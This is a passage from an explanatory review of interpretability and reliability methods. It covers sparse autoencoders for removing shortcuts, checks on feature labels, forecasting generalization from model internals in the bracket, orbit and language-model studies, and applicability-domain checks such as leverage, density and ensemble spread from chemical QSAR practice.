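The penalty in step 4 pushes the autoencoder to describe activations using few directions. Suppose the activations are x = (3, 4) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two can rebuild x with activities of 3 and 4, which add up to 7. The third can rebuild it alone with an activity of 5, so its penalty is smaller. If many inputs produce activations like x, researchers hope that this direction represents one thing those inputs share.

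The reconstruction is never perfect. In the autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M, a small language model, the error made up 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations. They keep this error as a separate term when they trace a prediction, because it can affect the output even though nobody can interpret it.

### Removing irrelevant features by hand

Marks and colleagues used their autoencoders to repair a classifier without any data that exposed its fault. A person does the following:

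1. Find the internal features that most affect the classifier's accuracy on its own training data, by estimating what would happen if each one were zero.
2. Read the texts that activate each of these features, and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant ones to zero.
4. If necessary, train the classifier a little more on the same data.

The test used short professional biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the profession perfectly. The final test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

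The researchers judged 55 of the 67 internal features that affected the model's output to be irrelevant to the task, including some that promoted language associated with women. The percentages in the table are from the balanced test. The middle column shows how often the output matched the person's gender (ideally 50%), and the last column shows accuracy for the worst-performing of the four groups.

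| Classifier | Profession correct | Output matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 internal features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 single units removed, chosen using balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The repaired classifier came close to one trained on balanced data. Human judgement also did well against an automatic choice of features. When the researchers used the balanced data to pick the 55 internal features most responsible for predicting gender, overall accuracy was again 88.5%, but accuracy on the worst group was only 62.9%. They gave up on repeating the manual review with single units because they could interpret almost none of them.

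After retraining, the classifier's output matched gender even less often, although gender and profession still corresponded perfectly in the biographies used for retraining. Retraining could have undone the repair by teaching the classifier to use other features in place of the removed ones, as a model can use wheezing in place of asthma. The removed features apparently contained most of the information about gender the classifier could use.

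This is the clearest evidence so far that a person can find and remove a shortcut by reading a network's internal features. But it's an easy case, because anyone can tell that pronouns are irrelevant to whether someone is a nurse, and the researchers judged the features themselves. A radiologist would find it much harder to judge features of a scanner's magnetic field. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeats the analysis of the biography classifier with an autoencoder specialised for rare concepts, and some of the influences on the prediction still lie in the error term.

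### How far can experts trust the features?

An autoencoder may miss a chemical concept that the language model has, so an expert who can't find the concept among the autoencoder's features can't conclude that the model lacks it. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) found that an autoencoder trained on general educational web pages captured 57.1% of the variation in a model's activations on chemistry texts. They then trained a small second autoencoder on the part of the activations that the first had missed, and the two together captured 71.6%. Adding the second autoencoder barely affected the results on general text.

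Simpler tools may work as well as sparse autoencoders when the expert already has a concept in mind. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compares probes built on autoencoder features with ordinary probes on raw activations across many datasets. The autoencoder features gave no consistent advantage. This result does not show whether autoencoders can help people find shortcuts they have not labelled, which was their main use in the biography experiment.

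With tens of thousands of features, some will seem to match any outcome by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applies a statistical safeguard called *knockoffs*. For each internal feature, software generates a fake one that has the same correlations with the other features but adds no information about the outcome. A regression then receives the real and fake features together, and each feature gets the score

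W = |weight of the real feature| − |weight of the fake|

For a useless feature, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are accidents. To keep false discoveries to about 10%, the method chooses a cut-off t at which

(1 + number of scores below −t) / (number of scores above t) ≤ 0.1

Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active features in one layer of Pythia-70M on 4,096 movie-review sentences to see which ones indicated a sentence's sentiment. The method selected 129 of them, so at most 11 features can have had equally strong negative scores.

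Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, but the test can't establish that. It can fail to select a feature because the sample is too small or because a similar feature already carries the same information. The guarantee for the selected features also relies on approximating their activity with a bell curve, although autoencoder features are often zero.

Knockoffs also can't replace the expert's judgement about relevance. In the professors-and-nurses data, features for gender predict the profession, so even a perfect knockoff test would keep them.

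Feature descriptions are another weak point, since language models usually write them and often grade them too. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, asked three interpretability researchers to check this process on 16,384 features from Gemma-2-9b, a larger language model. The researchers compared each description with the texts that activated the feature, and rated 45% to 51% of the features as well explained. Most of the rest were noisy, meaning that their texts had no common pattern to describe. A rule that relied only on automatic scores had classified 58% of the noisy features in a reference set as well explained.

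These percentages are rough. Each researcher gave a final label to only 85 to 106 features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. The hand labels had F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.65 against the reference labels, which one of the study's authors and a language model had produced. The classifier's labels had F1 scores of 0.23 to 0.29.

Some faults were visible only when a researcher compared the descriptions of different features. For example, one internal feature responded to words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. A medical feature labelled "bone spurs" could have similar gaps, and a clinician who tested it on a few typical X-rays would not find them.

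A description of an internal feature can also fit the training data but be wrong on other data. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training data contain only male doctors and no other men. One of its units responds to every doctor, and someone labels it "doctor". The label "male" would fit just as well, and only testing the unit on a female doctor or a man in another job could show which label is right. In a real case they cite, a feature for refusing requests was found in text formatted as chats but failed to carry over to ordinary web text. Experts who want to rely on an internal feature under new conditions have to check its meaning under those conditions too.

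### Did a model of orbits learn Newton's laws?

Physics makes it easier to check a model against the field's concepts, because the right answer is known exactly. The astronomer Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that depends on the masses m₁ and m₂ of the sun and planet and the distance r between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. To find out whether it had also learned about forces, they briefly retrained it on a new task and looked at how it generalised. If it already represented forces, a few examples should be enough for it to predict the rest. They chose this method over a probe because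 many different quantities can be readable from the same activations, and a probe can't show which of them the model uses.

They gave the network 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the others were poor. They then retrained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and had software search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

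F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which doesn't even contain the distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time. The odd formulas shouldn't be read as laws that the network had adopted, since a formula search will fit something to any set of bad predictions. They do show that the network didn't generalise as Newton's law would.

An experiment by the same researchers with the board game Othello hints at what such models learn instead. They took a network trained to predict legal moves and retrained it to output the whole board. It often got pieces wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. The network had kept about as much information about the board as it needed to predict legal moves.

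In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the missing forces to how Vafa and colleagues had set up the network. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate codes and started with no information about which codes were adjacent, such as 3,000 and 3,001. After training, the best linear reading of a coordinate from its code had an R² of only 0.86. A network needs accurate positions for two bodies to calculate 1/r².

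They trained new networks that received coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions each network could use, and probed for forces and the measurements of the ellipse.

| Past positions available | Forces, R² | Ellipse, R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

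Newton's laws explain the first row. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²

A network given only two past positions has to compute the acceleration, which depends on the force, while one given a hundred can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. The networks with longer histories also predicted more accurately, because the fitted ellipse was less sensitive to noise.

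All of these results come from linear probes, so they are evidence that the activations contain information about forces or ellipses, but not that the networks use it. In each case, the probes recovered even the less well-represented quantity with an R² of about 0.9. A stronger test would be to change the force encoded in the activations and see whether the planet's predicted path changes.

### What a mismatch means

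The network with a hundred positions contained a good description of an ellipse, which is a valid concept and a better one than force for predicting these orbits. A physicist who looked only for forces might decide that the network had learned no physics. Experts can also miss a valid concept because nobody in their field has worked it out yet. For example, a network that reads scans might represent a real sign of disease that radiologists haven't named.

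A mismatch can also come from how the concept is described. Vafa and colleagues note that probes of Othello networks give different results depending on whether the board is described by colour or by whose turn it is, although a player can convert either description into the other. An expert who tries only the field's usual description may miss a concept that the model does represent.

The mismatch in the retinopathy network was more worrying, because it occurred at a grade the network often got wrong. Where the predictions are accurate, as with the orbits, experts can ask when the model's concept and their own would give different answers. An ellipse describes the path of one planet around one sun. If a second heavy planet passes nearby, the path is no longer an ellipse, but the law of force still holds. Liu and colleagues expect a network based on forces to do better in such unfamiliar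 conditions, though they didn't test this.

Physicists can simulate the second planet. Dermatologists, by contrast, need photographs of the same lesions with and without a ruler to tell whether a network's unfamiliar feature is a new diagnostic sign or just the ruler in the photograph. They also need biopsy results to show which predictions were right.

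## Can a model's internals forecast its behaviour on unfamiliar data?

A forecast like the one about force-based orbit networks needs a strict test, which has three steps:

1. Inspect a trained model using only data like its training data.
2. Write down how it will behave on a particular kind of unfamiliar data.
3. Run the model on those data and compare.

If such forecasts were reliable, a hospital could use them to choose between models with equal test scores before any model made a prediction about a patient.

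### Two rules that fit the same training data

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 270 small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each model read a string of up to 40 brackets and answered true or false. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly:

- *Equal count:* the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
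- *Nesting:* the counts are equal, and at no point have more brackets closed than opened.

The string "(())" satisfies both rules and "(()" satisfies neither. The models trained only on strings of these two kinds, so their training data gave them no reason to prefer one rule. The unfamiliar strings had equal counts but broke the nesting rule, as in this example:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
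| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Opened minus closed so far | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The bracket at position 3 is a *violation* because the running total there is below zero. For this string, a model that counts brackets outputs true, while a model that checks nesting outputs false.

The 270 models differed in number of layers, random seed and a few other training settings, but all reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On the unfamiliar strings, 66 models answered true every time, 28 answered false at least 90% of the time, and many others fell in between.

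Another 18 models answered true whenever the first bracket was an opening one, a rule that nobody had planned. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, where it gets half of the false cases wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training, and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

A transformer's *attention heads* set how much information each position in a string takes from the positions before it. The bracket models gave their answer at a marker after the last bracket, so the researchers examined the attention weights there. In some heads, the weights separated violations from all other brackets. The researchers called a head *hierarchical* if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds. They forecast that any model with such a head would follow the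 nesting rule on unfamiliar strings.

One-layer models had no hierarchical heads and never learned nesting. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the unfamiliar strings, as forecast. About a third of the models that rejected most of these strings had no hierarchical head, so the forecast missed them.

Training settings strongly affect which rule a model learns, so the researchers also asked whether looking inside the models was necessary. The table gives the AUROC for picking out the models that followed the nesting rule.

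| Information used | New models, familiar settings | New models, unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the forecaster had already seen models with the same settings, the settings alone gave the best forecasts. When the combination of depth and regularisation was new, forecasts from the settings were little better than guessing, but the internals still carried some information. A hospital that buys a model from a company it hasn't dealt with before is closer to the second case.

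A second experiment used 79 larger transformers that turned English statements into questions. A model could learn from "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, because in that sentence they are the same word. The two rules produce different questions from "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". The researchers looked for attention heads that put substantial weight on the main clause's auxiliary. The reported figures imply that 45 of the 59 models with such a head followed the main-clause rule, compared with 8 of the 20 without one. The head's presence therefore helped predict which rule a model followed, but relying on it alone would have given the wrong answer for 22 of the 79 models.

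### A pattern that worked against the rule it predicted

Li and colleagues used *ablation*, which removes or disables part of a model to see what changes, to test whether the hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule. They made every head spread its attention evenly, which erased any tracking of violations.

The results depended on the type of head. A *violation-detecting* head always gives violations more weight, while a *sign-matching* head does so only if the whole string contains more closing brackets than opening ones. Otherwise, it favours the brackets that are not violations. Every unfamiliar string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so in the example above a sign-matching head would favour positions 1, 2 and 4 over position 3, the only position that proves the string is badly nested.

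Evening out the attention made models with violation-detecting heads follow nesting less often, as expected, but made models with sign-matching heads follow it more often. So the sign-matching heads interfered with nesting, even though their presence indicated that a model had learned it. The researchers suggest that these heads are either a side effect of learning to check nesting or a mechanism that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings.

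The researchers got this result by sorting the heads by their behaviour on the unfamiliar strings, which a forecaster would not have seen. When they sorted the heads by their behaviour on familiar strings instead, ablating either type tended to reduce nesting. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favoured violations on unfamiliar ones. The experiment shows that a predictive pattern can work against the rule it predicts, but not that this is typical. In the question task, ablating the predictive heads changed the results by less than a percentage point.

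Running the ablation only on familiar strings would have been misleading too. It lowered the bracket models' accuracy on those strings by only 0.6% on average, which might have suggested that the attention patterns hardly mattered. Its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were only weakly correlated (0.24).

### Predicting which answers are correct

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, studied one model's answers instead of comparing many models. They wanted to predict which answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model made by Meta, would be correct after a change in the questions. Their five tasks were:

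- finding the name that appears only once in a short story
- deciding whether a price lies within a range
- naming the country a city is in
- answering multiple-choice exam questions
- obeying an instruction to hide any knowledge of Harry Potter

Earlier research had worked out, at least partly, how language models solve these tasks. Take the story "Ann and Bob were working at the school. Bob decided to give a pen to", where the answer is Ann. The model computes whether the name it needs came first or second, and researchers can find the activations that hold this position. The better of the study's two methods, *counterfactual simulation*, uses those activations as follows:

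1. Run the model on the new story and record the activations that hold the position.
2. Run it on a familiar story that it answers correctly, but replace the position activations with the recorded ones.
3. Check whether the answer changes as it should. If the name in the new story came second, the model should now give the second name in the familiar story.
4. Repeat this with other familiar stories. The more often it works, the more likely it is that the model's answer to the new story is correct.

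The other method, *value probing*, needs less computation. It trains a linear classifier on familiar stories to decode the value "first" or "second" from the same activations. If the classifier has low confidence on a new story, the method predicts that the model's answer is wrong.

The researchers compared these methods with the model's confidence (the probability it assigns to its own words) and with an ordinary probe. They trained the probe to predict correctness from the activations at the last word of the question, without considering what those activations do. Half the answers in each test were correct. The table shows AUROC for five of the ten changes they tried.

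| Task and change | Confidence (best version) | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, written in Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Prices, new currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Countries, example cities all from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions, distracting extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, reworded request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

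Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes. Value probing was less consistent, scoring 0.777 for the new currency symbol but only 0.611 for the Chinese names. On familiar price questions, the ordinary probe had scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation 0.907. Anyone choosing a method by its results on familiar data would therefore have picked the ordinary probe, whose scores collapsed on unfamiliar data.

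In the country task, the language model was 89% accurate when the example cities all came from Vietnam, and both confidence and counterfactual simulation had an AUROC of about 0.93. When the cities came from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the AUROC of the model's confidence fell to 0.739, but counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

The methods read the model's activations on the new question itself, so this is not the strict test. They need no correct answers from the new conditions, so they could be used to warn a user about a particular answer. But a hospital can't use them to predict how a model will behave on questions nobody has asked yet.

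### Do the two studies conflict?

Huang and colleagues argue that only the internal features a model uses to make its predictions can reliably signal its behaviour. The bracket experiment conflicts with this as a general claim, because some heads predicted a rule they didn't help carry out.

The experimental results are compatible because the studies compare different things. Li and colleagues compared models with similar training. If learning to check nesting usually produces a certain attention pattern as a side effect, researchers can use that pattern to identify which models learned to check nesting. The language-model study kept the model fixed and changed the questions, so a feature that merely accompanied correct answers could become useless, like the ink marks around skin lesions.

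A forecast based on observation can fail in the same way when the models change. The AUROC of the hierarchical heads fell from 0.85 to 0.73 for models with unfamiliar settings, and larger failures are possible. *Neural Coherence* (2025) describes an internal measure that correlated with accuracy on new tasks in some experiments. In another experiment, the correlation was strong but negative, so using the measure to choose a model would have led to a bad choice.

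Huang and colleagues found that some activations in early layers strongly affected the model's answer but poorly predicted whether it was correct, so a causal role doesn't guarantee a good predictor either. They think the model easily computes the quantities these activations represent, whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive

Lee and colleagues propose three requirements for using interpretations to evaluate models. A claim about a model's internals should be *falsifiable*, meaning that a targeted test could prove it wrong. It should be *reproducible*, so that repeated analyses find the same mechanism and small changes to the data don't overturn it. It should also be *predictive*, meaning that researchers can use it to forecast what the model will do in conditions nobody has yet examined. They judged four families of methods by these requirements,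 including sparse autoencoders and probes. No family met all three requirements, and attention patterns didn't meet any.

The bracket study gives a more favourable picture of attention. Its forecasts could have turned out wrong, and most were right, so they were both falsifiable and predictive. They were only partly reproducible, since they worked across random seeds and in a second task but became less accurate with new training settings. Lee and colleagues apply a stricter version of the first requirement to claims used to repair a model, which need a stable component and a predictable effect when someone changes it. The heads fail this version. An engineer who strengthened sign-matching heads to encourage nesting could have made the model worse.

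The language-model study's claims are easier to falsify because each transplant of activations has a specific expected result. Its findings held across five tasks and repeated samples of the data, but nearly all the tests used one language model. Its method is less useful for prediction because it needs the new inputs.

Lee and colleagues also suggest that forecasts too uncertain to rely on could still help people choose good stress tests. If a translation model's internal features for profession and gender overlap, researchers could write test sentences about female doctors before anyone has seen the model mistranslate one. Similarly, a clinician who learned that a model's features for pneumonia and a particular scanner overlap could ask for X-rays from another scanner. These tests would then show whether the predicted problem was real.

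### How hospitals and climate models differ

Li and colleagues designed the task around two candidate rules, but they still missed the rule about the first bracket until they looked at the models' answers. A hospital doesn't have a list of the rules its model might have learned from thousands of measurements.

The researchers could also check how 270 models behaved on unfamiliar strings, which is how they established that the heads were informative. A hospital usually can't do this, because it has one model and no outcomes from future conditions. The bracket models had at most 153,000 parameters, far fewer than a network that reads X-rays. The researchers expect individual heads to have less distinct roles in larger models.

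In both studies, the correct answer for a given input also stayed the same. In medicine it can change, as it did for COVID-19 when the vaccine arrived. A model that doesn't receive vaccination status has the same activations for the same measurements before and after, so inspecting the model alone couldn't reveal that its predictions had become wrong.

Climate scientists are better placed to run the strict test. They could train many networks on a simulated cold planet, look for internal patterns that differ between them, and then test the networks on a simulated warm planet to see which patterns predict accuracy there. The result would still depend on how well the simulation represents a warmer climate.

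Even when people can forecast a failure, they may not be able to prevent it. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) compared four methods for correcting a language model's errors in a safety-critical task. None worked reliably, although the model's internal representations were nearly perfect. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms, reports that people have rarely used such methods outside research.

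### Forecasts for image models

*Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) compared image classifiers known to be robust to unusual versions of everyday photographs with classifiers known to be fragile. On ordinary photographs, many of the robust networks had a few activations far larger than the rest, and none of the fragile ones did. Counting the distinct human concepts each network represented did not distinguish the two groups. Because the robustness of these networks was already known, the study did not test whether their internals could forecast it.

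*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) uses a network's activations to forecast how it will perform on unfamiliar data. The activations for the images of one class form a cloud of points. The researchers measured how many useful directions each cloud spreads in and how efficiently the network compresses the variation within a class. A narrow, over-compressed cloud suggests that the network relies on only a few features, such as the grass behind a cow.

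The researchers took 20 network designs that the software library PyTorch offers in two versions. The newer version always scores higher on ImageNet, the collection of photographs both versions were trained on. Using only ImageNet, they forecast which version would do better on nine other collections once a new final layer was trained for each. Their measures produced a clear forecast for 14 designs, and were right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Choosing the version with the higher ImageNet score was right only 37% of the time.

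That contrast overstates what the measures add. They favoured the older version for 13 of the 14 designs, and choosing the older version every time would have been right in 67% of the same comparisons. For the skin images, one of the nine collections, the forecasts were right for 11 of the 14 designs, but the two versions' accuracy never differed by more than 3.4 percentage points.

The forecasts were also about new classes of image. When the researchers kept the same classes but added noise or changed the brightness, the measures no longer worked, and ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. A hospital that changes its scanner is closer to the second case, because the diagnoses stay the same while the images change.

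Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, tested a change of this kind. They used pictures of the same seven classes as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Models trained on three of these styles and had to classify pictures in the fourth. For each class and each training style, the researchers extracted a *circuit*, the units and connections that produce the prediction. They then calculated

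score = average similarity of same-class circuits − average similarity of different-class circuits

where each comparison is between two training styles. Suppose the circuits for dogs in photographs and paintings have a similarity of 0.8, those for horses 0.7, and the mixed pairs 0.3 and 0.2. The score is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. A low score means either that the network recognises dogs differently in different styles or that it uses much the same circuit for dogs and horses.

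Across 48 models, this score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on the unseen style, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was 0.73 for accuracy on held-out pictures in the training styles. On two larger collections, with 65 and 345 classes, the score's correlations were 0.82 and 0.79. Unlike Li's bracket experiment, this score doesn't require a known rule to look for.

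The score needs varied training data. When the researchers used only one training style, the correlation fell to between 0.39 and 0.52. A model trained at a single hospital would have the same problem, even if someone examined its circuits carefully. Banerjee and colleagues recommend using the score alongside ordinary validation to choose between models, and warn that a high score doesn't mean any individual prediction is correct.

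Medical researchers usually wait for data from the new setting, though the data don't have to be labelled. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) uses a model's confidence on unlabelled images to estimate its accuracy at another clinic or on another scanner. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) monitors a model's inputs and confidence after conditions change. It finds that changes in the input images are a useful early warning but don't always make the model less accurate.

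## How can an unreliable prediction be flagged when it is made?

Users can check each prediction when a model makes it and set the doubtful ones aside, even if nobody can forecast how the model will behave in new conditions. Chemists who predict the properties of compounds use the term *applicability domain* for the region of inputs in which a model's predictions are reliable, and regulators expect them to define it.

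### What chemical regulators ask for

A *quantitative structure–activity relationship* (QSAR) is a model that predicts a property of a compound, such as its toxicity, from features of its molecules. Since 2007, European law has encouraged companies to use these predictions where experimental data are lacking, provided they can show the model is valid (Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues, 2012, *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*).

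The conditions come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) ask for five things:

1. a precise definition of the property that the model predicts
2. an unambiguous algorithm
3. a defined domain of applicability
4. measures of how well the model fits its own data and predicts new compounds
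5. a mechanistic interpretation, if possible

The third principle exists because these models are simplifications that work only for certain structures, properties and ways of acting on the body. Under the fifth, model builders should consider why their features would be linked to the property and write the reason down. This applies only "if possible", because science may not have an explanation yet and the OECD accepts that a model without one can still be useful.

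### Leverage

For a linear model, chemists often measure how far a new compound lies from the training data by its *leverage*:

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

Here x lists the new case's features after an initial 1, and X has one such row for each training case. With a single feature, the formula becomes

h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where n is the number of training cases and x̄ is their average. If the training inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, the average is 5.5 and the squared distances from it add up to 82.5:

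input of 10: h = 1/10 + (10 − 5.5)²/82.5 ≈ 0.35

input of 20: h = 1/10 + (20 − 5.5)²/82.5 ≈ 2.65

The customary warning level is three times the average leverage of the training cases. That average is p/n, where p is the number of values the model has to fit and n is the number of training cases. A line has a slope and an intercept, so with ten training cases the warning level is 3 × 2/10 = 0.6. Leverage reaches that level at an input just below 12, slightly outside the training range, so an input of 20 is flagged and an input of 10 is not.

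Leverage, h, can also be used to estimate the fitted line's error. If the true relationship is a straight line and outcomes scatter around it with standard deviation σ, the fitted line's error at x has a standard deviation of σ√h, which is about 0.6σ at x = 10 and 1.6σ at x = 20. This calculation doesn't account for bends in the true relationship, which were the problem with the cooperative's crop model. If the cooperative's fields are spread evenly between 0 and 100 kg of fertiliser, a field with 300 kg has nearly 13 times the warning leverage. An agronomist would take that as a reason to distrust the forecast of 11 tonnes, but she couldn't use leverage to predict the actual harvest of 5 tonnes.

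### Ordinary values in an odd combination

The simplest check is to compare each feature's value with its range in the training data. This misses cases where each value is ordinary but the combination is unusual.

Suppose a model's 100 training patients have an average blood pressure of 125/80, with standard deviations of 20 for the first number and 10 for the second, and a correlation of 0.8 between them. Two new patients have readings of 145/90 and 105/90. All four numbers are one standard deviation from their averages, so a range check flags neither patient.

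With z₁ and z₂ for the distances from the average in standard deviations, and r for the correlation, leverage for two features is

h = (1/n) × [1 + (z₁² − 2r z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)]

| Reading | z₁ | z₂ | Leverage | Warning level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145/90 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 105/90 | −1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The second patient gets a flag because the two pressures usually rise and fall together. A clinician would also worry about a gap of only 15 between them, which can be a sign of failing circulation.

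Sahigara and colleagues compared several such checks on a model that predicts how strongly chemicals build up in living things. They used 95 test compounds from the same collection as the training data and 108 from another source. The table shows how many compounds each check flagged and how much of the variation in buildup the model explained among the rest.

| Check | Flagged of 95 | Explained in the rest | Flagged of 108 | Explained in the rest |
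|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.797 | 0 | 0.616 |
| Range of each feature | 0 | 0.797 | 2 | 0.678 |
| Distance from the centre, allowing for correlation (equivalent to leverage) | 6 | 0.791 | 5 | 0.624 |
| Distance to the five nearest training compounds | 8 | 0.797 | 13 | 0.745 |
| Smallest bulging shape around the training data (convex hull) | 22 | 0.789 | 31 | 0.721 |
| Density of training data nearby | 29 | 0.831 | 46 | 0.766 |

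The checks disagreed widely about the same compounds. On the first set, predictions were more accurate for the six compounds furthest from the centre than for the others. Flags helped more on the second set, where the compounds differed more from the training data. There the nearest-neighbour check achieved most of the density check's improvement while flagging fewer than a third as many compounds. Sahigara and colleagues conclude that no single method suits every model, and recommend comparing the results of several.

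### How closely distance tracks error

Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, tested a density check on data about metals, steels and superconductors, along with one artificial dataset. Their method places a small bump on every training case and adds the bumps up, so the total is high where training cases are crowded and zero far from all of them. A new case x then gets a dissimilarity score between 0 and 1:

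d = 1 − density at x / highest density at any training case

They trained four types of model on each dataset, holding out both random cases and whole clusters of similar cases, and sorted the held-out predictions into ten groups by d. In 16 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, a cut-off on d perfectly separated the groups where the model did worse than a constant guess from those where it did better. The researchers warn that they chose each cut-off using the same groups, which makes the result look better than it should.

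Individual predictions were harder to sort, because a model can be right about a strange case by luck. For a random forest that predicts how atoms move through metals, 57% of predictions had errors small enough for the researchers to count them as good. Among the predictions that the check accepted, 96% were good, and it accepted 89% of all the good ones. For a forest that predicts when materials become superconducting, a cut-off chosen in the same way accepted nearly every prediction, so the share of good ones stayed at 62%. A stricter cut-off would have raised that share but rejected more good predictions.

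The check also became less accurate when the model had hundreds of features instead of 25 or 50. *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) uses the check in online models for 33 material properties to mark every new prediction as inside or outside the domain.

### Distance inside a network

Photographs and crystal structures don't come as short tables of features. For these, builders can measure distance in a network's *representation space*, using the activations of its last layer before the output:

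1. Run every training case through the finished network and store its activations.
2. Run the new case through the network.
3. Measure the distance from its activations to those of, say, the 20 nearest training cases.
4. Flag the case if the distance is larger than for nearly all training cases.

*MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested 15 checks of this general kind on networks that predict crystal properties. The study left one group of materials, such as carbides, out of training, then measured how well each check could tell that group from new materials of the kinds seen in training. Across 264 combinations of network, property and missing group, the best check averaged an AUROC of 0.531, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

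To find out why, the researchers trained classifiers that were told which materials were unfamiliar. For two of the five properties, these classifiers reached an AUROC of about 0.60, so the activations contained some information that the checks had missed. For the other three, including bulk modulus (a material's resistance to compression), the classifiers did no better than guessing. A network may be able to predict bulk modulus from little more than density and average bond stiffness, and discard the details that make a carbide recognisable. The differences were still visible in the materials' chemical composition, so a check on the original inputs might have found them.

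Predictions for unfamiliar materials aren't always bad. In 111 of the 264 combinations, the network's average error was no larger on the missing group. In the other 153, the distance checks worked better the more the error had grown. The researchers also tested how well the flags matched error by withholding the predictions that each check ranked as most unusual. On a scale where withholding at random scores 0 and withholding the worst predictions first scores 1, the checks averaged between 0.14 and 0.37. The checks therefore helped somewhat, but most unreliable predictions would have reached the user without a flag.

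### Disagreement among separately trained models

Another check is to train several models, an *ensemble*, and see how much their predictions differ. With M models, the spread is

s = √[ (1/M) Σ (ŷₘ − ȳ)² ]

where ŷₘ is the prediction of model m and ȳ is the average prediction. Three neural networks trained on the cooperative's records might all forecast about 3.5 tonnes for a field with 50 kg of fertiliser, but 9, 11 and 13 tonnes for one with 300 kg. The spread rises from almost nothing to 1.6 tonnes, and the second forecast gets a flag.

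Three linear models trained on different samples of the same records would all forecast about 11 tonnes at 300 kg, because several hundred fields determine the slope precisely. Three random forests would all forecast about 5, so at least one of the two ensembles is badly wrong even though its members agree. Disagreement within an ensemble reveals what the data didn't determine, but it can't reveal an error that every member makes. Combining models of different types helps. OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) gives agreement more weight when models differ in their training data, methods or features. It cites an international guideline on impurities in medicines that requires two models, one based on expert rules and one on statistics.

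A small spread also becomes less reassuring far from the training data, where predictions most need checking. Schultz and colleagues rescaled the spread of their ensembles to match the typical error on held-out cases, but the match generally got worse as d increased.

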